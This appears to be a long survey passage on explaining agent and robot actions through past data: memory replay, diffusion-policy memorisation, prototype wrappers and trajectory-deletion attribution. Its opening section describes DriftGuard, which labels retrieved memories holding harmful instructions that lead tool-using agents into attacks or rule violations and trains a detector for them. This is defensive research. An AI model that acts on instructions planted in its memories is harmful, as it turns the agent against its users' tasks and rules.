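The most direct way to test whether a memory influenced an action is to return the agent to the moment before the action and change that memory. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, do this to label memories that lead tool-using agents astray. They restore the agent, its tools and its environment to their recorded state, then continue twice with the same random seed. One continuation uses the four memories the agent originally retrieved. In the other, a language model has rewritten one of those memories to remove suspected harmful instructions while keeping the rest of its content.

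A language model then extracts the first executable decision, such as a tool call, from each continuation and ignores the agent's stated reasons. A program compares the tools, arguments, order and targets of the calls. The agent also continues to the end of the task so Pan and colleagues can check whether the rewrite prevented an attack or a rule violation, or rescued a failed task. They run each pair three times and take a majority vote on each outcome.

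This design avoids several earlier problems. Positivity holds because the agent did retrieve the memory. No other memory takes its place, and the comparison covers the action as well as success. But the rewrite removes only suspected harmful content, so if the action stays the same, the rest of the memory may still have caused it. Testing the delivery robot's past junctions would require a different rewrite, such as changing the recorded left turns to right turns.

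Pan and colleagues don't report how often the three repeats agreed, but a detector they trained on the labels provides indirect evidence. Its area under the precision-recall curve, a measure suited to finding rare cases, was 0.582 with labels from one replay and 0.614 with labels from three. Chance would give about 0.11. Four or five replays brought no further improvement. This suggests that repetition removed some random errors, but it would not remove an error that affects every repeat in the same way.

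Such errors are a real possibility. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, gave a model 1,157 pairs of a question and a memory of a web page visit, and compared its answers with and without the memory. Four other memories stayed in the input both times. Exact repeats within a session always gave the same label: helped, hurt or unchanged. But moving the memory to a different position in the input changed 10% of the labels. Three identical repeats could therefore agree on a label that a trivial change would overturn. (Pan and colleagues' repeats may vary more, since they mention changes in memory order as a reason for repeating.)

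The averages were more stable than the individual labels. On average, a memory raised the score by 0.33 more on questions whose answers it contained than on other questions of the same type, and the difference was still positive in a new session and with another model. Yang and colleagues also paired memories with randomly chosen questions. These memories corrected 11.8% of the wrong answers and spoiled 14.5% of the right ones. Some of these memories contained useful information, so not all of the changes were accidental, but one changed answer is still weak evidence that the model used a memory's content.

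A majority vote can also hide a real effect. Suppose the delivery robot chooses its turns at random according to its policy, and neutralising one past junction lowers the probability of a left turn from 0.9 to 0.6, with a right turn as the only alternative. If the original and altered continuations draw their random numbers independently, they will differ in 42% of pairs. In a majority vote over three pairs, most pairs will therefore show no change 62% of the time. Two continuations would differ in 18% of pairs even if nothing were altered, so the experimenter also needs replays with the memories unaltered for comparison.

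Estimating how often the robot turns left in each condition would be better. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) similarly resamples whole steps of a run under the same policy and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. With about 15 replays per condition, a fall in the rate of left turns from 0.9 to 0.6 would be twice its standard error. The experimenter could also randomise which of the three junctions to neutralise on each replay, including several at once, to detect junctions that are each enough to produce the turn.

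## Robot diffusion policies described as lookup tables

In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that a diffusion policy, a common kind of robot controller, memorises its training data so thoroughly that it behaves like a lookup table. On their account, it finds the training image closest to what the robot sees and replays the movement that went with that image. An engineer could then explain a movement by showing its nearest neighbour, a single training example, although the policy holds that example only in its weights and has no separate store to search while it runs.

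### From random noise to a movement

These robots learn by imitation, without a reward. A person demonstrates a task several times while the system records camera images and movements, and a network learns to predict the movements from the images.

A diffusion policy predicts a short sequence of actions at once. During training, a program adds random noise to a demonstrated sequence, and the network learns to estimate the noise from the corrupted sequence and the camera images. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time:

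$$x^{k-1} = \alpha\,\big(x^k - \gamma\, \varepsilon_\theta(x^k, k, o) + z\big).$$

Here $x^k$ is the sequence with $k$ denoising steps left, $o$ is what the robot observes, $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise, and $z$ is a small amount of fresh noise. The values of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ follow a fixed schedule. The robot carries out the finished sequence $x^0$, then observes again and generates another.

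Engineers typically train a diffusion policy, a network with over 100 million parameters, on 50 to 200 demonstrations. They keep training until it fits those demonstrations closely but predicts held-out ones badly. This is normally a sign of a poor model, yet the robots perform well. When He and colleagues stopped training at the point of lowest held-out error, the policy could not reproduce even the movements it had trained on. They concluded that these policies work because they memorise.

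A small experiment illustrates the idea with a diffusion model trained to generate points on the outline of a star. A large network trained on a few points produced only those points, but one trained on 100,000 traced the whole outline. On other shapes, the model also filled in small gaps between training points that lay close together, so even in this example memorisation was a matter of degree.

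### Thirty cups

For the main experiment, He and colleagues trained a diffusion policy to grasp a cup. They gave it 30 demonstrations, each with the cup in a different position, and spread the positions evenly over the workspace except for an empty square in the middle. The robot had one fixed camera and one on its wrist.

He et al. then placed the cup between training positions, moved it slowly across the empty square, and moved it out of the fixed camera's view. In other tests, they left the cup in a training position but added unfamiliar objects such as a hammer, changed the lighting, or replaced the fixed camera's picture with a photograph of a cat or dog. A policy that had learned how the movement depends on the cup's position should blend neighbouring movements when the cup is between training positions, and behave erratically when shown a cat. They report that the policy instead reproduced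 a training sequence almost exactly in every case. When the cup was between training positions, the sequence came from one of the four nearest demonstrations.

They measured the match with a similarity score:

$$S = 1 - \frac{d(\tau, \tau_1)}{d(\tau_1, \tau_2)},$$

where $\tau$ is the policy's sequence, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the closest and second-closest training sequences, and $d$ is the average distance between matching points. Suppose $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are 20 mm apart. An output 2 mm from $\tau_1$ scores $1 - 2/20 = 0.9$, an exact copy scores 1, and an output halfway between the two scores 0.5. The score doesn't measure whether the movement was any use. A robot that perfectly replays the wrong demonstration also scores 1.

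Scores were close to 1 when the cup was in its training positions. This is weak evidence of memorisation, because a policy that had learned a general rule should produce the same movements. The tests with the cup between those positions and the tests with altered images are more informative.

In a workshop version of the paper, He and colleagues added two simulated tasks with 196 training demonstrations each. The average score was 0.88 for moving a can from one table to another and 0.82 for placing a square ring on a peg. These scores are less impressive than they look because an output placed at random on the straight line between the two closest sequences would score 0.75 on average. Such an output is never farther from the nearer sequence than half the distance between the two.

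### An explicit lookup table

If the diffusion policy is a lookup table, a simpler program that explicitly looks up demonstrations should perform as well. He et al. built one, the Action Lookup Table (ALT). An image network turns both camera views, and optionally the position of the robot's hand, into an embedding. Training makes the embeddings of two altered copies of the same frame more similar and those of different frames less similar. ALT stores the embedding of every demonstration frame, finds the one most similar to the current view, and returns the actions recorded from that frame onwards. If the best match falls below a similarity threshold, ALT reports that the scene is unfamiliar.

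The table compares ALT with the diffusion policy and with a search for the training image whose raw pixels are closest. The success rates come from trials on the real robot under conditions like those in training.

| Method | Success | Time per decision | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest image by pixels | 63.3% | 0.09 s | not given |
| Diffusion policy | 100% | 2.65 s | 5.3 GB |
| ALT | 100% | 0.009 s | 45.5 MB |

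The Action Lookup Table (ALT) needed 0.34% of the diffusion policy's time and 0.85% of its memory. The demonstration it retrieves is also a faithful explanation of its last step, because the robot is replaying that demonstration.

The diffusion policy and ALT succeeded equally often, but they evidently don't always choose demonstrations in the same way. He and colleagues also checked whether each method picked the right demonstration in seven altered scenes. In two of them, the diffusion policy picked a wrong one while ALT, with the settings that gave 100% success, picked the right one. ALT therefore shows that a lookup is enough for this task, but not that the diffusion network performs the same lookup.

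### Copying a movement and choosing it by resemblance

According to the lookup hypothesis, the network memorises movements and chooses which one to reproduce by finding the closest training image. The cup results are good evidence that the network had memorised movements and could reproduce them, but much weaker evidence that it chose each movement this way.

He and colleagues say this search happens in the network's latent space, meaning its internal embeddings, but their evidence comes from comparing movements. The best evidence for a search is that when the cup was between training positions, the network produced one of the four neighbouring movements. A network could do this without comparing images, for instance by estimating the cup's position and producing the movement it had learned for that region of the table.

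One could test the lookup-table description by choosing a layer of the diffusion network in advance and computing which training image is closest to the current image in that layer. As the cup slides from one training position to the next, the robot's movement should switch where the closest training image switches. If it switches somewhere else, closeness in that layer doesn't determine the movement.

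The unfamiliar images are harder to reconcile with an explanation based on resemblance. Given such images, the policy kept returning to the same one or two training sequences. A picture of a dog doesn't look like any particular cup scene, so a screen that presented the replayed demonstration as "the most similar past case" would mislead the engineer. "The movement this policy falls back on" would be a better caption. It is possible that all strange images have embeddings near the same one or two training images, much as a few examples with large gradients came up for almost any input in Hanawa and colleagues' tests. The nearest-image rule would then hold inside the network, but it would no longer give a reason that a person could recognise. (He and colleagues describe replacing only the fixed camera's picture, so the wrist camera may still have shown the real scene.)

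### A policy that does retrieve

Pari, Shafiullah and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Representation Learning for Visual Imitation*, built a robot policy, VINN, that retrieves by design. It finds the $k$ demonstration frames closest to the current image and averages their actions:

$$\hat a = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-d_i}\, a_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-d_i}},$$

where $d_i$ is the distance between the embeddings and $a_i$ is the recorded action. If one neighbour at distance 1 moved 10 mm left and another at distance 2 moved 10 mm right, their weights are 73% and 27%, and the robot moves about 4.6 mm left. Without the first neighbour, and with nothing in its place, it would move 10 mm right.

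Given 71 demonstrations of opening cabinet doors, VINN opened the doors shown in the demonstrations 80% of the time, compared with 53.3% for the strongest alternative. In new scenes, the success rates were 40% and 3.3%.

In VINN, as in Neural Episodic Control, an engineer can calculate exactly what each retrieved frame contributes. VINN has a further advantage because Pari and colleagues trained its image network on the frames without the actions, so a recorded arm movement can affect the robot only through the lookup. The engineer can change a left movement to a right one and work out the full effect without retraining. The full effect of deleting a whole frame is harder to work out, because the image also helped to train the network.

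The similarity score measures copying, not retrieval. When VINN averages two equally close demonstrations, its output lies halfway between them and scores 0.5, although it retrieved both. The diffusion policy scores close to 1, although it has no store of demonstrations to retrieve from.

### Removing the matched demonstration

To test whether a particular demonstration was responsible for a movement, an experimenter would remove it, retrain the policy and show the policy the same scene. Under the lookup hypothesis, the policy should switch to the demonstration with the next-closest image, just as the next case fills the empty slot in a retrieved set. A policy that had learned a general relation between the cup's position and the movement would move almost as before, because it would still learn that relation from the other 29 demonstrations.

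The experiment would need several training runs with the demonstration, several without it, and others that leave out a demonstration the output did not match. This seems feasible with only 30 demonstrations, but no one appears to have published it for a diffusion policy. Researchers have estimated such effects with influence functions instead. The empty square in the cup experiment comes close, but He and colleagues didn't train a second policy with demonstrations inside the square for comparison.

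The closest published experiment replaces the whole training set. In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) trained two diffusion policies on a simulated threading task, each with its own 200 demonstrations. They gave both policies the same unseen observations and starting noise. As training went on, the policies' actions first became more similar, then less similar. Each policy's actions also moved closer to its own demonstrations.

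This is direct evidence that the choice of training data affects what a policy does, and that the effect grows late in training. It doesn't link any action to a particular demonstration, because all 200 changed at once. But Sun and colleagues included a control that the similarity score lacks, comparing how far the policy's actions and fresh expert actions each were from the training actions. If a person's new attempt is as close to an old demonstration as the robot's movement is, the closeness isn't evidence of copying.

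### Larger datasets and other networks

He et al. expect diffusion policies to generalise more as datasets grow, and their evidence covers only small datasets. Others dispute how far the lookup-table account applies even to current policies.

Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, accept that a lookup table might explain simple tasks such as moving the can. They argue that it can't explain success on Tool-Hang, a simulated task that demands precise insertion. They studied flow policies, close relatives of diffusion policies, and pushed the robot slightly off the demonstrated path. They then measured how far each predicted action $a$ was from the nearest linear combination of the expert actions in neighbouring states:

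$$\min_c \lVert a - A c \rVert,$$

where the columns of $A$ are those expert actions. Flow policies stayed closer to such combinations than policies trained to predict actions in one step, although both were equally accurate on held-out demonstrations. Pan and colleagues therefore attribute good control to staying among plausible actions, which doesn't require copying any one of them. But the measure can't tell blending from copying, since an exact copy and a halfway blend both score zero.

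Their other results weaken the idea that memorisation explains what is special about diffusion. Across 28 benchmarks, one-step policies with the same network designs did about as well as flow policies on most tasks, and fell behind mainly on those that required high precision.

A theoretical argument cited by He and colleagues also supports memorisation: a network that minimised the usual training objective perfectly could only reproduce its training examples. Real networks may not behave this way. In *Is Your Diffusion Model Actually Denoising?*, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) found that diffusion models conditioned on an input such as a camera image depart from an idealised denoising process, whatever their size or amount of training data. They suggest the cause is a bias towards outputs that change smoothly as the input changes. A strong bias of this kind would favour blending between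 neighbouring cup positions over jumping from one to the next.

Policies trained on the same small dataset can differ in whether they copy training actions. *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies* (2026), a later version of the lookup paper, compares three kinds of policy trained on the same data. The diffusion policy again replayed training actions. ACT, which predicts action sequences with a transformer, blended them but performed poorly in unfamiliar scenes. GR00T, a vision-language-action model with extensive earlier training on other data, also blended them but performed well in those scenes. Conference slides from He's group describe GR00T's behaviour in unfamiliar scenes more cautiously, as a mix of blending and memorisation. An explanation that cites one demonstration might therefore be right for the diffusion policy and wrong for GR00T, even if both robots made the same movement.

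A model can still memorise after extensive earlier training. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a benchmark for vision-language-action models, responds to reported success rates above 90%, which it attributes largely to rote memorisation of fixed mappings from the training set. This claim is broader than saying that a model replays a demonstration. A model that performs the same task whatever the instruction has memorised a mapping, but its movements may blend many demonstrations.

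Fitting the demonstrations closely is not always an advantage. Sun and colleagues trained a real robot to push a T-shaped block, using 680 demonstrations, and compared a policy saved after 46 passes through the data with one saved after 200. Across 20 starting states, the earlier policy's success rate was 10 percentage points higher on single attempts and 20 points higher when counting at least one success in five attempts. In simulation, longer training often maintained or raised average success, but the policies no longer succeeded occasionally from difficult starting states. The same policy may therefore generalise fairly well early in training and rely on its demonstrations later, so testing one saved version doesn't establish whether the others act as lookup tables.

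Repeating the cup experiment with 300 or 3,000 demonstrations would show more directly how copying depends on the amount of data, but the similarity score would be a poor measure of copying because demonstrations lie closer together when there are more of them. An output 2 mm from the closest sequence scores 0.9 when the two closest sequences are 20 mm apart, but 0.5 when they are 4 mm apart. The score could therefore fall sharply even if the policy copied as accurately as before.

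## Prototype states attached to a trained agent

He et al. looked for the past cases behind a trained policy by comparing its movements with its demonstrations. Another approach is to choose a few typical states, called *prototypes*, attach them to the trained agent, and explain each action by the prototype the current state most resembles. At a left turn, the delivery robot's screen would show a standard left-hand junction with the caption "this looks like that". Whether the caption is true depends on how the designer attached the prototypes.

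### A wrapper in place of the output layer

Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, wanted an agent that cannot act without its prototypes. Their Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net) starts from a trained policy that ends in a linear layer:

$$\pi(s) = W f(s) + b.$$

PW-Net keeps the encoder $f$, with its weights frozen, and discards the rest. For the delivery robot, an engineer would pick one state as a typical left turn and another as a typical right turn. The encoder turns the current state into an embedding $z = f(s)$. Each prototype $j$ has its own small projection network $h_j$, which transforms both $z$ and the prototype's embedding. If $p_j$ is the transformed prototype and $d_j = \lVert h_j(z) - p_j \rVert$, the similarity score and the action are

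$$\text{sim}_j = \log \frac{d_j^2 + 1}{d_j^2 + \varepsilon}, \qquad a = \sum_j W'_j\, \text{sim}_j.$$

The engineer sets the weights $W'_j$ by hand. Only the projections learn, by imitating the original agent's actions on recorded states.

Suppose a positive $a$ steers the robot left, and the left and right prototypes have weights +1 and −1. With $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, a junction at squared distance 0.01 from the left prototype and 1 from the right prototype gets similarity scores of 4.61 and 0.69. The output is 4.61 − 0.69 = 3.92, so the robot turns left. Without the left prototype, the output would be −0.69 and the robot would turn right.

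Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2023) used this design in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Heterogeneous Energy Storage Systems*, with weights of +1 for charging a battery and −1 for discharging it. They fixed the weights because learned ones could tie a prototype to several unwanted actions. They designed the four prototype states by hand, from intuition about when trading electricity is profitable. The agent may never have been in those states, so each one shows a typical case but not necessarily a past one.

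In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) take the prototypes from real trajectories instead. They run the trained agent and record its embeddings and actions. They then train a small network to group the states for each action around a movable point, while preserving the local geometry of the embeddings. The recorded state nearest each point becomes the prototype for that action, and PW-Net training proceeds as before. The table gives the average rewards they report.

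| Environment | Original agent | PW-Net | PW-Net with automatic prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing | 219.56 | 220.72 | 220.91 |
| Pong | 12.07 | 10.72 | 14.96 |
| Bipedal Walker | 312.32 | 308.27 | 312.10 |
| Lunar Lander | 214.75 | 216.38 | 218.01 |
| Acrobot | −85.54 | −84.67 | −83.12 |
| Humanoid Standup | 74,931 | 74,980 | 75,113 |

For Car Racing and Pong, Vamshi and Yang took PW-Net's results from the original paper, so those comparisons are less direct than the others. The wrapper usually loses little performance, but in the version of the energy task with a battery, hydrogen storage and realistic costs for both, Xiong and colleagues' wrapper scored 7.43 and the original agent scored 12.42.

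Two agents can earn similar rewards while choosing different actions. Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco (2023), in *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*, found that PW-Net chose the same action as the original Pong agent 88.9% of the time. Their variant, which learns its prototypes, agreed 88.1% of the time and scored more than the original, 13.03 against 11.94. If PW-Net controls the paddle, its prototypes determine every move through the formula. If the original agent keeps control and PW-Net only supplies explanations, about one explanation in nine is for a move the agent didn't make.

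### An imitator trained from outside

Ragodos, Lin and colleagues (2022) designed *ProtoX* to work without access to the agent's network. It learns from 30,000 recorded pairs of a game state and the agent's action.

ProtoX first trains its own encoder to place two states close together if they occurred close in time and the agent took the same action in both. A further layer can bring together states that look different but call for the same action, such as Mario approaching a hole and Mario approaching a green pipe. A penalty limits how much this layer distorts the distances. ProtoX learns several prototypes per action, and every 25 passes through the data it replaces each one with the nearest recorded state. It predicts an action by adding up the current state's similarities to all prototypes, using learned weights. After merging duplicates, Ragodos and colleagues needed only 12 to 42 prototypes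 per game.

ProtoX predicted the agent's action 93% to 96% of the time on 10,000 test states per game in Pong, Seaquest and two levels of Super Mario Bros. Game agents often repeat an action for many frames, so an imitator could score well by recognising that little has changed. Ragodos and colleagues therefore also tested ProtoX on states where the agent had just switched actions, and it was right 84% to 94% of the time.

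The researchers also trained an ordinary image network, which uses no prototypes, on the same records. In Pong it matched the agent 95% of the time, as often as ProtoX did. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that the agent itself compares states with prototypes.

### Agreeing for different reasons

Suppose the delivery robot follows arrows on the floor, and an imitator has learned to turn left wherever the wall is blue. An engineer compares them at 1,000 junctions.

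| Arrow | Wall | Junctions | Robot | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | blue | 495 | left | left |
| right | white | 495 | right | right |
| left | white | 5 | left | right |
| right | blue | 5 | right | left |

The robot follows arrows and the imitator follows wall colour, but they agree 99% of the time because the two cues almost always match. The imitator's typical left turn will probably be a blue-walled junction with a left arrow, so it will look like a correct explanation of the robot's left turns. But repainting a wall changes only the imitator's choice, and in a building with randomly coloured walls the two would agree only half the time. If arrows and colours had matched at all 1,000 junctions, agreement would have been perfect but no better as evidence of the robot's reasons.

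This problem affects one of ProtoX's demonstrations. Ragodos and colleagues trained a Mario agent that never jumps and always runs into the first enemy, a Goomba. ProtoX matched the fatal moment to a state at the start of the level with no obstacles. The researchers then masked parts of this prototype and found that only the sky seemed to affect its similarity to the current state. They concluded that the agent fails because it looks only at the sky. However, the masking tested what affects ProtoX's similarity score, not what affects the agent's actions. An imitator can reproduce an agent that never jumps without representing the Goomba, whether or not the agent detects it.

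PW-Net is less exposed to this problem because it shares the original agent's encoder. If the encoder discards wall colour, the wrapper can't use it either. But if the encoder retains both the colour and the arrow, the projections could rely on the colour even though the original output layer relied on the arrow.

### What people learn from the prototypes

Kenny and colleagues report that users of PW-Net calibrated their trust better, and performed better at their task, than users of black-box agents or standard explanations. Vamshi and Yang ran a similar study with two groups of 25 people. One group saw the automatically chosen prototypes for a racing car, and the other read that the car had learned from millions of simulations. Both groups rated how safely the car would drive in 20 scenes. Their ratings were similar for the ten ordinary scenes, but the group with prototypes was better at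 anticipating the car's failures in the ten scenes with new road types or red obstacles.

The second group saw no example pictures, so the study can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of seeing ordinary roads. Someone who notices that none of the pictures contains a red obstacle may reasonably expect a crash, even if the prototypes are unrelated to how the car drives. A third group shown random frames of normal driving would have helped separate the two effects. Participants also rated how well each prototype represented its action, and slightly preferred the human-chosen prototypes except for acceleration.

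Other wrappers do not use example states. MIT News reported in September 2026 on the Concept-Wrapper Network, which describes a self-driving car's decisions in terms of concepts to help people anticipate the car's mistakes.

### Minimal tests for a similarity measure

All these designs need a measure of similarity. The randomisation test checks whether a measure's ranking of examples changes when the network's weights are random, and the identical class test checks whether the top example has the predicted class. Besides these, Hanawa and colleagues proposed an identical subclass test. They randomly merged the original classes into two large ones, trained a network on those, and checked whether the top example came from the same original class as the input. For example, retrieving a frog to explain why a cat was classified as an animal would fail this test.

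The table gives results for eight of the 14 measures, averaged over image, text and tabular data.

| Similarity measure | Randomisation | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | failed | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| Distance in last hidden layer | passed | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Cosine in last hidden layer | passed | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Cosine over all hidden layers | failed | 87.1% | 73.8% |
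| Dot product in last hidden layer | failed | 57.9% | 28.4% |
| Influence functions | passed | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Dot product of gradients | passed | 70.1% | 40.3% |
| Cosine of gradients | passed | 99.6% | 75.3% |

Only the cosine of gradients did well on all three. Dot products, like influence functions, favour examples with long vectors, and the cosine removes that advantage by dividing by length.

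These results come from classifiers, but the tests have rough equivalents for agents, with the action as the class and the reason for it as the subclass. PW-Net's measure is closest to distance in the last hidden layer, which was much better at matching classes than subclasses. With a single prototype for "jump", a wrapper would have to use the same picture to explain jumping over a hole and jumping over a pipe. ProtoX deliberately groups such states together. This is reasonable if the agent treats them alike, but agreement on actions can't show that it does.

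Later work has both adopted and questioned the tests. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) uses both class tests as standard measures and notes that, with $C$ balanced classes, a random score would pass in one case out of $C$. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025), the attribution method TRAK gave informative scores even when it used a network with random weights. Some similarity between the rankings from trained and random networks may therefore reflect real structure in the data rather than a fault in the measure.

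Researchers who study which input features matter to a network have also questioned the randomisation test. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method whose scores depend on the network can still fail the test, for example because of how the experimenter processed those scores.

### Alike to the network, alike to a person

PW-Net takes its similarity formula from ProtoPNet, an image classifier that Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2019). ProtoPNet identifies a bird by comparing patches of its photograph with stored patches from training photographs. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) objected in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that people can understand these comparisons only if the network's similarity scores match what looks similar to them. They showed that the network sometimes gives high scores to patches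 that look different to people and low scores to patches that look alike.

In their first experiment, they added noise to photographs of birds, too faint for people to see. The network still classified the species correctly, but it matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach. The noise moved at least one of the five best-matching prototypes to a different place in 99.5% of 200 photographs with one network and 93% with another.

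In the second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues used ordinary JPEG compression instead of specially designed noise. They trained networks on photographs of 200 species, after compressing the photographs of 100 of them. People barely notice the difference, but when the networks were given uncompressed versions of the test photographs, similarity to the prototypes dropped sharply and accuracy fell from 80–82% to 45–50%. The networks had used traces of compression to recognise species, and the displayed prototypes did not show this. The same could happen to the delivery robot if most of its recorded left turns came from a different camera.

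Even if the objection holds, ProtoPNet still computes its predictions from the similarity scores for its prototypes. The picture misleads because viewers supply their own idea of why the two patches are similar. In PW-Net, the projections determine which differences between two embeddings affect the similarity score, and a picture of the prototype doesn't show which differences have no effect.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested a remedy for each problem. Training on images with added adversarial noise reduced the success rate of the first experiment to 34% and 27%, but also lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Compressing random training images from all species made the similarity scores more stable, though not completely stable, and kept accuracy on uncompressed photographs within two percentage points of a normally trained network's.

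Others have tried to bring the network's measure of similarity closer to human judgments. PIP-Net, a later classifier, trains its prototypes to keep different-looking patches from ending up close together, and ProtoX's first training stage has a similar aim. *Improving Prototypical Part Networks with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining* (2023) uses a reward model to reweight prototypes after training. Selecting prototypes that people like makes the display more plausible, but we would need a separate test to tell whether it also reveals more about the network.

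### Removing or replacing a prototype

When PW-Net controls the agent, an engineer can set one prototype's weight to zero and calculate the new action, as in the steering example. This shows how much the prototype contributed to the wrapper's decision in that state, but not why the original agent acted as it did, because the original output layer never used the prototype.

The effect of replacing a prototype is harder to interpret. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, replaced a bird classifier's prototypes with parts of car photographs that had similar embeddings, and it still identified birds with 85% accuracy. The prototypes could therefore have been essential to the calculation even though the pictures were interchangeable. If an engineer swaps one junction for another and the agent still makes the same turn, the engineer should check how far the embedding moved before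 concluding that the prototype didn't matter.

A more demanding test would label a right-hand junction as the typical left turn and train the projections again. At that exact junction the distance is zero, so the left prototype gets its maximum score of 11.5. But the score falls to 4.6 at a squared distance of only 0.01, so the projections might learn to imitate the robot almost everywhere else. If the new wrapper drove as well as the old one, the pictures would be little more than labels for actions. Some evidence suggests that the choice of prototypes does matter. With cluster centres as prototypes, Vamshi and Yang's wrapper scored −1.56 in Car Racing and −19.47 in Pong. (In Xiong and colleagues' version of this comparison the final weights were also learned, so the prototypes may not be the only difference.)

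Removing a prototype from ProtoX can change only ProtoX's prediction, because the agent doesn't use the prototypes. To learn about the agent, the experimenter would have to edit the game screen. For the Mario that never jumps, one could recolour the sky or remove the Goomba and see whether the agent's action probabilities change. If the agent and ProtoX responded alike to many such edits, that would be much better evidence that both rely on the same features of the screen than agreement on ordinary frames.

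None of these edits tests the training claim, because the encoder finished training before the prototypes were chosen. To find out whether the robot turns left because it trained on the junction shown on the screen, researchers would have to train a new agent without that junction.

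## Deleting groups of training trajectories and retraining

In *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) explained the actions of offline reinforcement learning agents by removing some of their training trajectories and retraining. Ideally, they would have found the smallest set of trajectories whose removal changes the agent's action in a given state. But even 60 trajectories have about $10^{18}$ subsets, and testing each one would mean training a new policy. They therefore grouped the trajectories into clusters and removed one cluster at a time.

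### Five steps from a dataset to an explanation

1. A sequence model reads each trajectory and outputs a vector for every observation, action and reward. The average of these vectors is the trajectory's embedding.
2. A clustering algorithm called X-means groups trajectories with similar embeddings and chooses the number of clusters itself.
3. A program computes one embedding for the full dataset, $\bar d$, and one for each dataset with cluster $j$ missing, $\bar d_j$. It adds up the trajectory embeddings, divides by a constant and applies a softmax.
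4. The researchers train a new policy $\pi_j$ on each reduced dataset, with the same algorithm, settings and starting weights as the original policy $\pi$.
5. For a given state $s$, the program compares the original action with the action of each new policy, and attributes the action to the cluster whose removal changed it most.

If several clusters tie in the last step, the program picks the one whose removal changed the dataset's embedding least:

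$$K(s) = \arg\max_j\, \text{dist}\big(\pi(s), \pi_j(s)\big), \qquad c(s) = \arg\min_{j \in K(s)} W(\bar d, \bar d_j).$$

$K(s)$ is the set of tied clusters, $c(s)$ is the cluster finally named, and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are. The tie-break substitutes for the original aim of finding the smallest set. Ties should be common when the agent chooses between moves like left and right, and very rare when the action is a set of forces on a robot's joints.

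The program then chooses three trajectories from the named cluster by matching them to the current state and action, and shows them to the user as the explanation.

### A move explained by distant trajectories

Deshmukh and colleagues tested the method in a small grid world, in Seaquest (an Atari game about a submarine) and in HalfCheetah (a simulated two-legged runner). In the table, the estimated value is a policy's expected total reward from the starting state.

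| | Grid world | Seaquest | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | 60 | 717 | 1,000 |
| Clusters | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Actions changed by removing one cluster | 2–14% | 90–94% | forces differ by varying amounts |
| Estimated value, all data | 0.306 | 86.0 | 131.5 |
| Estimated value, one cluster removed | 0.286–0.306 | 3.0–89.2 | 83.6–138.8 |

In the grid world, the agent gets +1 for reaching a goal, −1 for falling into lava and −0.1 for any other move. In one cell near a corner, it moves right. Of the three trajectories shown for this move, one passes through the cell and the other two stay some distance away. Deshmukh and colleagues conclude that distant experience can significantly influence a decision.

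This is plausible because the value of a move depends on later rewards. A trajectory that ends in lava on the far side of the grid can lower the value of every route that leads there. A display of the nearest recorded states would miss that trajectory, just as a display of the nearest training images would have missed the dog pictures that helped Koh and Liang's fish classifier.

### Four claims and a reproduction

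Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories': A Reproducibility Study*, checked four claims from this work. They found partial support for three and could not support the fourth.

The first claim is that a policy trained on fewer trajectories has a lower estimated value. In the reproduced grid world, removing cluster 6, which received half of all attributions, lowered the value from 0.307 to 0.287 and changed about 16% of the actions. But in Q\*Bert, another Atari game, removing data raised the estimates. In the original results, removing either of two clusters in Seaquest or any of three in HalfCheetah also raised the estimate, although Deshmukh and colleagues write that the full-data policy matched or exceeded the others in all three environments. A lower value shows that a cluster helped the policy as a whole, but it doesn't explain any particular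 action.

The second claim is that the trajectories in a cluster show similar behaviour, such as falling into lava or refilling the submarine's oxygen. Abdel Sadek and colleagues examined this with other encoders and clustering algorithms. The third claim is that distant trajectories influence decisions. They added a quantitative measure for this claim because the original evidence was mostly examples.

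The fourth claim is that people can identify the trajectories behind a decision. In the original study, ten people who knew the grid world well chose the attributed trajectory as the best explanation 70% of the time. In a second task, nine of the ten judged one attributed trajectory relevant, but another attributed trajectory did no better than a random one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran a study with 20 people and could not support the claim.

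Even a clear success would have shown only that the explanations are plausible. Deshmukh and colleagues interpret agreement between people and the attributions as a sign that people understand the real causes, and disagreement as a sign that people overlook them and need the method. On this interpretation, no result of the study could have counted against the attributions.

Feng, Bot and colleagues (2024) reported more favourable results in a second reproduction, *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"*. They concluded that the method is effective in all three original environments, but that people found its explanations harder to interpret in the more complex ones.

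### Retraining alone can change an action

Removing training data and retraining the network is an intervention, so unlike resemblance, it can support the claim that the data influenced the action. But retraining with a different *random seed*, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data, can also change the action.

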